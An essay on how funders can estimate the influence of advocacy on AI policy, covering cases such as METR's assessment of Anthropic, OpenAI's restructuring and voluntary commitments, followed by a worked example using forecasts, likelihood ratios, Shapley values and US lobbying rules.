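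If ARC Evals had never existed, companies would probably still have written safety policies, because governments were asking for them. The policies might have come later, or might not have linked specific capabilities to specific safeguards. That link is ARC Evals' most distinctive contribution, and it reached the law in a weaker form, since California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds.

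These policies have changed what at least one company does. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, including filters against help with biological weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached a threshold in its policy. Anthropic might have added some of those filters without the policy, but the policy determined when it had to decide.

In February 2026, TIME reported, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe if less careful competitors continued. A funder who had credited METR's predecessor with that commitment in 2023 would have needed to revise their estimate of the group's influence.

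### Whether companies kept their commitments

Two studies have checked whether companies did what they promised.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 2023 onward. The average score was just over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), averaging 17 percent, with 11 companies scoring zero.

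Those scores reflect only what the companies disclosed. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero, so the 17 percent probably understates how well companies protect their models. The scores could also overstate the commitments' effect. OpenAI published the results of outside safety testing of GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it made the commitments, so it would have earned some of its 83 percent without them.

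The easy part of the Seoul commitments to verify is whether a company has published a policy. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the content of 12 published policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have reached 52 percent. Companies might reasonably object to being judged by standards from industries such as nuclear power, but a group that reported "12 companies adopted safety frameworks" would still be counting some policies with very little substance.

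Neither study estimates what the companies would have done without the commitments. An evaluator could partly address this by scoring each company's conduct just before it signed and again a year later. Companies that didn't sign would be an imperfect comparison group, because those that did were probably already more interested in safety.

### OpenAI's restructuring

Advocates have a more concrete claim about OpenAI's ownership. A non-profit had controlled OpenAI's business since the company began raising money from investors in 2019. In December 2024 the company announced a plan to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, which can weigh a public mission alongside profit. The non-profit would have received shares but lost control.

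In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers including Geoffrey Hinton signed an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Coalitions of California charities also wrote to the state's attorney general. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said the board made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general.

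Taylor's statement is good evidence that outside pressure contributed, but it doesn't separate the advocates' influence from the officials'. The attorneys general had legal power over the charity's assets, and OpenAI needed them not to object. Delaware's attorney general had told a court in December 2024, months before the April letter, that a review of the plan was under way. Elon Musk was also suing to block the change. The officials might therefore have demanded the same concession even if nobody had written to them.

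Alternatively, the letters may have given the officials legal arguments, or made it politically harder to approve the plan. The lawyers in the two offices would know, and an evaluator could ask them what they had told OpenAI by the end of March and whether their position changed in April. If they had already insisted on non-profit control, the letters would deserve little of the credit for that term. The public record contains strong evidence that the attorneys general influenced the decision and moderate evidence that the advocates did.

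How much the advocates won depends on the baseline, as it did with OpenAI and the EU's AI Act. The May plan left the non-profit with much more power than the December plan would have, but it also removed the old structure's limits on investors' profits. The organizers of the open letter were not satisfied and wrote again a week later. When OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit held about 26 percent of the company and could appoint its directors. The attorneys general had also obtained further conditions on safety. Whether non-profit control changes any decision will only become clear when safety and profit conflict, and outsiders may not hear about those decisions.

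### METR and Anthropic's threshold

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for this kind of acceleration in its safety policy. Because the two events were so close together, one could easily appear to have caused the other.

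Anthropic's stated reason for the admission makes it less likely that METR's assessment influenced it, but does not rule that out. The threshold applies if the acceleration is either observed or expected. Anthropic said it had relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR had mostly measured past progress, but its assessment and Anthropic's reasoning overlap on the overall rate of progress.

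The five-day gap is also misleading. Anthropic redacted parts of the assessment before publication, so its staff must have seen at least a draft before 5 November. The company also had METR's data all along and could have reached the same conclusion itself. And a company preparing to go public has legal reasons to disclose important risks, whatever an outside evaluator finds.

There is some evidence that METR influenced the announcement. In a separate review that month, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. If METR made that criticism privately in September or October, and Anthropic had not planned to declare the threshold met until later, METR may have brought the announcement forward, which would be influence on its timing but not its conclusion. An evaluator would need to know when Anthropic first drafted an internal statement that the threshold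 had been met, and when it first saw METR's findings. Until someone publishes those dates, the evidence that METR caused the announcement is weak.

METR's assessment was valuable because it let outsiders compare Anthropic's account with an independent one. A funder could reasonably pay for that even if Anthropic would have made the same announcement on the same day without it.

### A six-week delay

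On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of pretraining, the longest stage of building a model, for its next system. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, while staff improved security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic delayed unilaterally nine months after giving up its promise to do so, so the text of its policy was a poor guide to its conduct.

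Many people had urged AI companies to slow down that year, and some of their organizations may list the delay among their results. Even if one of them caused it, the effect on the risks they care about could be small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, from the AI Futures Project, models the six-week training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and other companies' work continue during the delay.

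A funder can combine this with an estimate of influence. Suppose a campaign raised the chance of the delay by 10 percentage points, which would be impressive for a decision made inside one company. Using 2.5 days as the effect of the delay, the campaign's expected contribution would be

0.10 × 2.5 days = 0.25 days, or six hours

If the funder had instead credited the campaign with the full six weeks, it would have overestimated the campaign's contribution by a factor of 168. Most of that error would have come from treating a delay in training as an equal delay in dangerous capabilities, and the rest from assuming that Anthropic would never have acted without the campaign.

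The six hours shouldn't be taken too literally, because the two to three days are a modeled estimate and cover only postponement. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and better protection against theft of its next model could matter more than a few days of delay. A funder who wants to know whether the delay improved either should ask what security and alignment work Anthropic finished by January that it would otherwise have finished later or not at all.

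## How a funder could estimate influence

The estimate that a campaign contributed six hours to Anthropic's delay depended on a guess that the campaign had raised the chance of the delay by 10 percentage points. A funder can do better by writing down such a guess before anyone knows the result, then collecting the evidence needed to revise it. A small funder can do most of this with a spreadsheet and, for a few of its grants, an outside interviewer.

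In this invented example, a foundation gives $150,000 to a six-person group that wants to change how one US state buys AI. The state's purchasing department is rewriting its standard contract terms. The group wants a clause that lets agencies test an AI system before paying for it, using data the vendor has never seen.

### Two forecasts before the grant

The foundation first names the change it hopes for, precisely enough that a stranger could later mark it true or false: "By 31 December 2027, the state's published AI contract terms will let agencies test a system on data the vendor hasn't seen." It then forecasts the chance of this happening if it makes the grant and if it doesn't:

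expected influence = chance with the grant − chance without it

If the foundation puts the chances at 45 percent with the grant and 35 percent without it, it expects the grant to add 10 percentage points, at a cost of $15,000 per point.

The 35 percent is the harder number to estimate, because it has to include what other people will achieve anyway. In this state, a public employees' union and a university lab already want a similar clause, and a neighboring state has one. Even funders with good data can misjudge this. GiveWell (2025), which recommends grants to health charities, reviewed its grants for vitamin A in Nigeria and concluded that more children would have received the vitamin without the grants than it had first estimated.

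The person who wants to make the grant also has a reason to underestimate the chance that the department would adopt the proposal without the grant. A colleague who hasn't met the group should therefore make that forecast, starting from how often the department has adopted comparable proposals. The foundation could also ask outsiders, as GiveWell does when it posts some of its forecasts on the public forecasting site Metaculus.

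Vague wording can make a forecast impossible to score. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) includes a forecast by Open Philanthropy staff that a grantee would "play a lead role" in securing more than 20 commitments to stop keeping hens in cages. Evaluators could count the commitments but still disagree about whether the grantee had played a lead role.

GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports that GiveWell and the organizations it works with are often too optimistic about timelines, so the foundation could add a forecast with a deadline one year later. It could also forecast a weaker and a stronger version of the change, such as a clause that allows testing and one that requires it. GiveWell's *University of Warwick* (2025) similarly gives a project to recruit policymakers from poorer countries a 60 percent chance of at least ten recruits and a 40 percent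 chance of at least twenty.

### Records and drafts

While the grant runs, the group logs its contacts with officials, including those that had no result, and sends the foundation a same-day copy of every written request. Without dated copies, a group may later believe it asked for whatever the officials eventually did. The foundation saves each draft of the contract terms when the department publishes it, because agencies often replace old versions on their websites.

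Output counts are useful at this stage. Oxfam's *Process Tracing*, a draft protocol for evaluating the charity's campaigns, has evaluators document what a campaign did before they look for its effects, since a campaign that did very little probably didn't cause much. If the group has logged no contact with the department after six months, while the first draft is open for comment, the foundation should call the group. The group may have a good explanation, but it is better to hear it while the terms can still change.

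If the group asks for many changes, the foundation can also check whether the purchasing department rewrote the provisions the group worked on more often than the ones the group ignored. If the department rewrote both equally often, the group's success rate would be very little evidence of influence. GiveWell used this kind of comparison for $13 million in grants that paid for advice to Tanzania's government on treating children with pneumonia. According to GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better*, the share of clinics that stocked the recommended antibiotic rose from about 48 to 90 percent. The government was already working toward that goal, so GiveWell couldn't tell how much the advice had added. But stocks of the antibiotic grew faster than stocks of medicines the grants didn't target, which is indirect evidence that the advice helped.

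### Weighing the claim

The department adopts the clause. The group writes in its annual report that, after 22 meetings and a 30-page paper, it "secured the state's right to test AI before buying it".

The foundation can estimate how likely that is from its two forecasts. In 100 cases like this one, it expects the clause to pass 45 times with the grant and 35 times without it. The grant would have made the difference in 10 of the 45 successes, or 22 percent. This assumes that the group's work never causes the defeat of a clause that would otherwise have passed.

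The foundation next hires an outsider to interview the officials who wrote the terms and the vendors' association that opposed the clause. The interviewer doesn't say which group the evaluation concerns, and asks what each draft contained and where the ideas came from before asking for opinions. For each piece of evidence, the foundation estimates how likely that evidence would be if the clause had depended on the group, and how likely it would be if the clause had been coming anyway. It then uses the likelihood ratio to update its probability that the clause depended on the group, as it would for a count of meetings.

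| Evidence | Chance if the clause depended on the group | Chance if it was coming anyway | Estimate that the group made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point from the forecasts | | | 22% |
| The draft from before the group's first meeting has no testing clause | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| The next draft uses the group's unusual definition of "unseen data" | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| An official says the department had planned to copy the neighboring state's testing clause | 15% | 45% | 30% |

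The copied definition shows where the words came from, but a department that had already decided to allow testing might still borrow a good definition. The foundation gives this a 20 percent chance, although the copied definition would count as a "signature" under Oxfam's protocol, one that points unequivocally to a single cause.

The final estimate is a 30 percent chance that the clause would not have appeared without the group's work. By that estimate, the work raised the clause's chance of appearing by 30 percentage points, at a cost of $5,000 per point. The method treats the three pieces of evidence as independent, which is rarely quite true. For example, the official who remembers the neighboring state's clause may also have pasted in the definition.

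### How wide the answer is

The $5,000 looks precise, but it changes a great deal with small changes in the assumptions.

| What changes | Chance that the group made the difference | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | $5,000 |
| The chance without the grant was 25%, not 35% | 55% | $2,750 |
| The chance without the grant was 42%, not 35% | 10% | $15,500 |
| The official's statement turns out to be worthless | 56% | $2,700 |
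| The official produces a written plan dated before the group's first meeting | 11% | $13,200 |
| Both changes that favor the group | 78% | $1,900 |
| Both changes that count against it | 3% | $48,000 |

In the row with the written plan, the assumed chance of finding such a plan is 5 percent if the clause depended on the group and 50 percent if it didn't. The highest cost is 25 times the lowest, so the foundation should report the range along with its best estimate. The table also shows that a single document could cut the estimate from 30 to 11 percent, so the interviewer should ask for it.

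The foundation should also include its failed grants in the average. Suppose it made four such grants, and the other three clauses failed. It spent $600,000 and gained 30 points, so each point cost $20,000. An annual report that described only the successful grant would make the foundation's money look four times as effective as it was.

### Sharing credit in a coalition

The foundation may also fund the union and the university lab, and each could truthfully claim some credit for the result. Suppose only the union can get the department to consider testing. The group and the lab can each supply technical help, but that help matters only if the department is interested.

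| Who works on the clause | Chance the department adopts it |
|---|---|
| Nobody, or anyone except the union | 15% |
| The union alone | 25% |
| The union with either the group or the lab | 35% |
| All three | 45% |

Without the group, the chance would have been 10 points lower, and the same is true of the lab. Without the union, it would have been 30 points lower. These effects add up to 50 points, although all three together raised the chance by only 30. The same problem arose with the Senate vote on state AI laws.

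The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley developed in the branch of mathematics called cooperative game theory, divides the gain so that the shares add up to the total. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective charity, describes it as the average of a participant's counterfactual impact over every way the participants could have come together. The foundation imagines the three joining one at a time:

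credit = average, over every order of joining, of (chance after joining − chance before)

There are six possible orders. The group adds 10 points if the union has already joined and nothing if it hasn't. The union comes before the group in half of the orders, so the group's credit is 5 points. The lab also gets 5 points. The union adds 10 points if it joins first, 20 if it joins second and 30 if it joins last, so its credit is the average, 20 points. The three credits add up to 30 points.

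If the foundation gave each of the three organizations $150,000, it paid $450,000 for 30 points, or $15,000 a point. Adding up their separate effects would have given 50 points, or $9,000 a point.

There is some dispute about when to use these shares. Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that simple counterfactuals often mislead when several parties are involved, and the essay *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cooperation. That claim is too strong for decisions about new grants. Suppose any one of three groups could have secured a clause alone. Each would get a third of the credit. If a fourth group with the same ability joined them, it would get a quarter without changing the outcome. A funder that wanted to maximize its share of the credit would have a reason to fund the fourth group.

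If the union and the lab would carry on regardless, the foundation should use the 10 points to decide whether to renew the group's grant. The 5 points are useful when the foundation adds up what the whole coalition achieved. The method also requires a guess for every combination of participants. Three groups have eight combinations and ten have 1,024, so a small funder should usually treat all the minor participants as one.

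### Size, durability and harm

A change in probability doesn't show how much the clause matters. If the department would otherwise have adopted a weaker clause with half the protection, the group's 30 points are worth 15. If the clause also has a 60 percent chance of surviving the next rewrite, and the foundation counts a removed clause as worthless, the 15 points fall to 9. The cost per point rises from $5,000 to about $17,000.

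Sixty percent may be too high for AI policy. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause unilaterally after about two and a half years. A funder can revisit a few old grants each year to see which results have lasted, and adjust its durability estimates accordingly.

The clause could also do harm, for example by delaying useful systems or discouraging small vendors from bidding. Oxfam's protocol requires evaluators to investigate every negative outcome they find, but limits them to three extra positive ones. This is sensible because the group already has a reason to report good results, and its funder may not think to ask about bad ones. The foundation could start by asking the vendors' association about harm. It should subtract the harm from the benefit if it can put both on the same scale, and otherwise report the two together.

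### Are the forecasts just guesses?

The 45 and 35 percent are guesses, but every funder makes such guesses, whether or not it writes them down. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, acknowledges that Open Philanthropy's grants depend on subjective judgments about what will happen with and without a grant. For instance, Open Philanthropy justified a grant to California YIMBY, a group that wants the state to build more homes, by arguing that even a "very small improvement" in the state's chances of building millions of homes would make the grant highly cost-effective. This forecast compares outcomes with and without the grant but includes no numbers that anyone can check later.

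Written forecasts can be scored. The Brier score is the average of

(forecast − result)²

where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. By March 2022, according to Prieto, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 forecasts about their grants and scored 743 of them, with an average of 0.217. That is only slightly better than always answering 50 percent. Events they considered at least 90 percent likely happened only a little more than half the time, but only eight forecasts were in that group.

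GiveWell had similar results. It had scored 198 of the 660 forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023. Events it thought unlikely happened slightly more often than it predicted, and events it thought likely happened slightly less often. For example, events that it gave an average chance of 17 percent happened 25 percent of the time.

At Open Philanthropy, the same people usually made and scored the forecasts about a grant, so they could give themselves the benefit of the doubt. A small funder should have someone else score them. Open Philanthropy's staff also made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes, with three to eight in each write-up. Spending an hour on the two forecasts that matter most to a grant would probably be more useful than making eight quick ones.

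Once the foundation makes a grant, it will never learn what would have happened without it. It can score its forecasts of what happens without a grant only for applicants it turned down, so it should forecast their results both with and without a grant too. It should also note whether a rejected applicant found the money elsewhere, since the work may have gone ahead anyway.

A small funder will never collect enough results to show that its grants add 10 percentage points. It would need about 370 grants and 370 comparable cases without one to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing 45 percent from 35 percent. General research doesn't provide an estimate for a specific case either. Lerner (2020), in *Informational Lobbying*, reviewed studies of lobbying with information and was 85 percent confident that it can shift policy, but this doesn't show how large the effect would be on one clause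 in one state.

If a foundation writes its forecasts down, scoring them can still show that a particular staff member is too optimistic, or that the foundation predicts no better than chance. If several funders used the same template and pooled their results, they could learn more, including whether groups do worse with officials who already have a plan.

### Laws, purchasing and companies

The same steps work for other kinds of decisions, but the evidence comes from different places.

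| | Change to name | Versions to save | People to interview | Rival explanation to check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and agency rules | A section and its new wording | Every version of the bill, or the proposed and final rules | Drafters, committee staff, the losing side | The text was likely to pass as it stood |
| Government purchasing | A contract term and the contracts it covers | Draft terms, tenders, signed contracts | Contracting officers, vendors | An existing template, or an order from above |
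| AI companies | A published commitment or an observable practice | Every version of the safety policy | Current and former staff who worked on it | The company had already planned it, or regulators asked for it |

A bill can fail after a group has improved it, as California's SB 1047 did, so the foundation should forecast each stage separately. Suppose a grant raises an amendment's chance of getting into a bill by 20 percentage points, and the bill has a 25 percent chance of becoming law. The grant then adds 5 points to the chance that the amendment becomes law, if the grant doesn't affect the bill's chances of passing. If the amendment gets in but the bill fails, the foundation could still record the first stage as a success, since a later bill may reuse the wording.

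A published purchasing term still has to be written into contracts, so the foundation could also forecast what share of new contracts will include it a year later. Where agencies can choose whether to use the term, that forecast may matter more than the first.

For companies, the foundation may depend on an employee who will say in confidence when an idea first appeared in an internal document. If nobody will talk, the foundation should stay near its starting estimate (22 percent in the example), because the silence isn't evidence for or against the group. The same applies if the published policy never changes but the group says the company's practice did.

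### Lobbying rules and confidentiality

US tax law affects how a foundation can use this procedure. Federal tax law defines lobbying as trying to influence legislation. Alliance for Justice's *Administrative Advocacy*, a guide for non-profits, explains that asking an agency to change its rules or policies is not lobbying, so a private foundation can pay for that work directly. The example is easier than most because the clause is in an agency's contract terms, not a bill. State and federal disclosure laws may define lobbying more broadly.

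If the group wanted the same clause in a state law, the foundation couldn't earmark its grant for lobbying. It could still support the group's general work, or pay for the parts of a project that aren't lobbying. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012) describes a $200,000 project with $20,000 budgeted for lobbying. A private foundation can give up to $180,000, as long as it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying. If it gives the full $200,000, it makes a taxable expenditure of $20,000. According to Alliance for Justice's *The Project Grant Rule* (2023), the foundation also can't be the project's only funder.

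A grant counts as earmarked if the foundation and the group agree, orally or in writing, that the money is for a specific purpose. A grant letter that made the next payment depend on amending a bill would probably be such an agreement, while a private forecast about the bill is not. A foundation should therefore get legal advice before it names a policy change in a grant agreement. General support is often the safest choice, but it makes influence harder to estimate because the grant isn't tied to one decision. In that case, the foundation can ask which changes the group is pursuing with its whole budget, make forecasts for those, and credit itself in proportion to its share of that budget.

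Some funders face fewer restrictions. Public charities, including community foundations, can earmark grants for lobbying, according to Alliance for Justice (2022), and donors can create a 501(c)(4) organization to support lobbying. A grantee that is a charity has its own limit. Under the optional spending test in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity that spends $2 million a year on its mission can spend up to $250,000 of it on lobbying. The limit never exceeds $1 million, and the charity pays a 25 percent tax on anything above its limit. A group close to its limit can't just hold more meetings with legislators when a promising bill appears, so a low count may mean only that the group had to stay within its limit.

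Confidentiality is a problem for every funder. A log of which officials asked for help could embarrass them, and a company employee who confirmed an account could lose their job. Messages to a government can also become public, as OpenAI's paper for EU officials did. The outside interviewer could keep the names private and give the foundation only dates, roles and conclusions. The interviewer could also show the evidence to a second reader, equally bound to confidentiality, so the foundation wouldn't have to rely on one person's judgment.

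Interviews can also harm a campaign by showing opponents or undecided officials how it works. Oxfam's protocol gives the campaign priority over the evaluation. If the evaluator decides not to approach someone for this reason, the report has to explain why and describe how the gap weakens its findings. A funder can usually avoid the problem by interviewing people after the policy decision.

### What it costs and which grants to review

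The forecasts and records might take the foundation's staff only a day per grant and the group an hour or two a month. Interviews and a careful comparison of drafts take much more time and money. Oxfam's *Measuring the difficult stuff (empowerment, resilience) and learning from the results* gives a cost of £15,000 to £40,000 per review, including staff time, and a funder should expect to pay more now. Oxfam's *When we rigorously measure effectiveness, what do we find?* reports that the charity cut its target from about 40 reviews a year to about 30, partly to avoid overburdening its staff.

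Most foundations have little money for this. Buchanan's *Making Evaluation Matter* (2013) describes a 2011 survey in which the median foundation spent 2 percent of its grantmaking budget on evaluation. The Hewlett Foundation's *The value of our evaluations* reports that Hewlett had nearly doubled its spending but reached only 1.3 percent, short of its 2 percent target, and that better evaluations cost more. About a quarter of the foundations in CEP and CEI's *Benchmarking Foundation Evaluation Practices* spent $40,000 a year or less on evaluation, which would pay for one or two reviews at Oxfam's prices.

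A $30,000 review of every $150,000 grant would use up a fifth of the money. Reviewing one grant in ten would cost 2 percent, the same share the median foundation spends on evaluation. The foundation should choose most of these grants at random, as Oxfam does. If it makes the selection after the grants end, every group has a reason to keep honest records throughout. Larger grants can have a better chance of selection, as long as the foundation accounts for that when it averages the results.

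The foundation can use output counts to choose a few more cases to investigate, such as a group with sixty meetings and no named result, or one that claims a major change after two meetings. The second group may be exaggerating, or it may work with hardly any visible output, as the campaign on the World Bank's nuclear ban did. The interviewer would need to find out which, because the counts alone don't distinguish the two. The foundation should keep these cases out of its average, since it picked them for being unusual.

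Groups may still hide their failures if they think they will lose their next grant after a bad review. The foundation could promise that an unsuccessful campaign won't count against a group but that a falsified log will. It would have to keep that promise for several years before grantees believed it.

Choosing grantees at random can also help the foundation estimate the effect of its grants, which reviews cannot do directly. If it has money for five grants and ten applicants who look equally good, it could draw lots and follow all ten. Ten is too few for a clear answer, but the foundation or several funders together could add more applicants each year. Applicants would lose little, since staff would otherwise be choosing between them on very weak evidence.

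Influence on purchasing can be tested faster because there are so many buyers. The group in the example could list 80 cities that buy AI, approach a random 40 about the testing clause, and leave the others until the following year. If 20 percent of cities would adopt the clause anyway and the group's help raised that to 50 percent, the trial would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would probably miss a 10-point effect, so the group should say before it starts that a null result would not rule one out.
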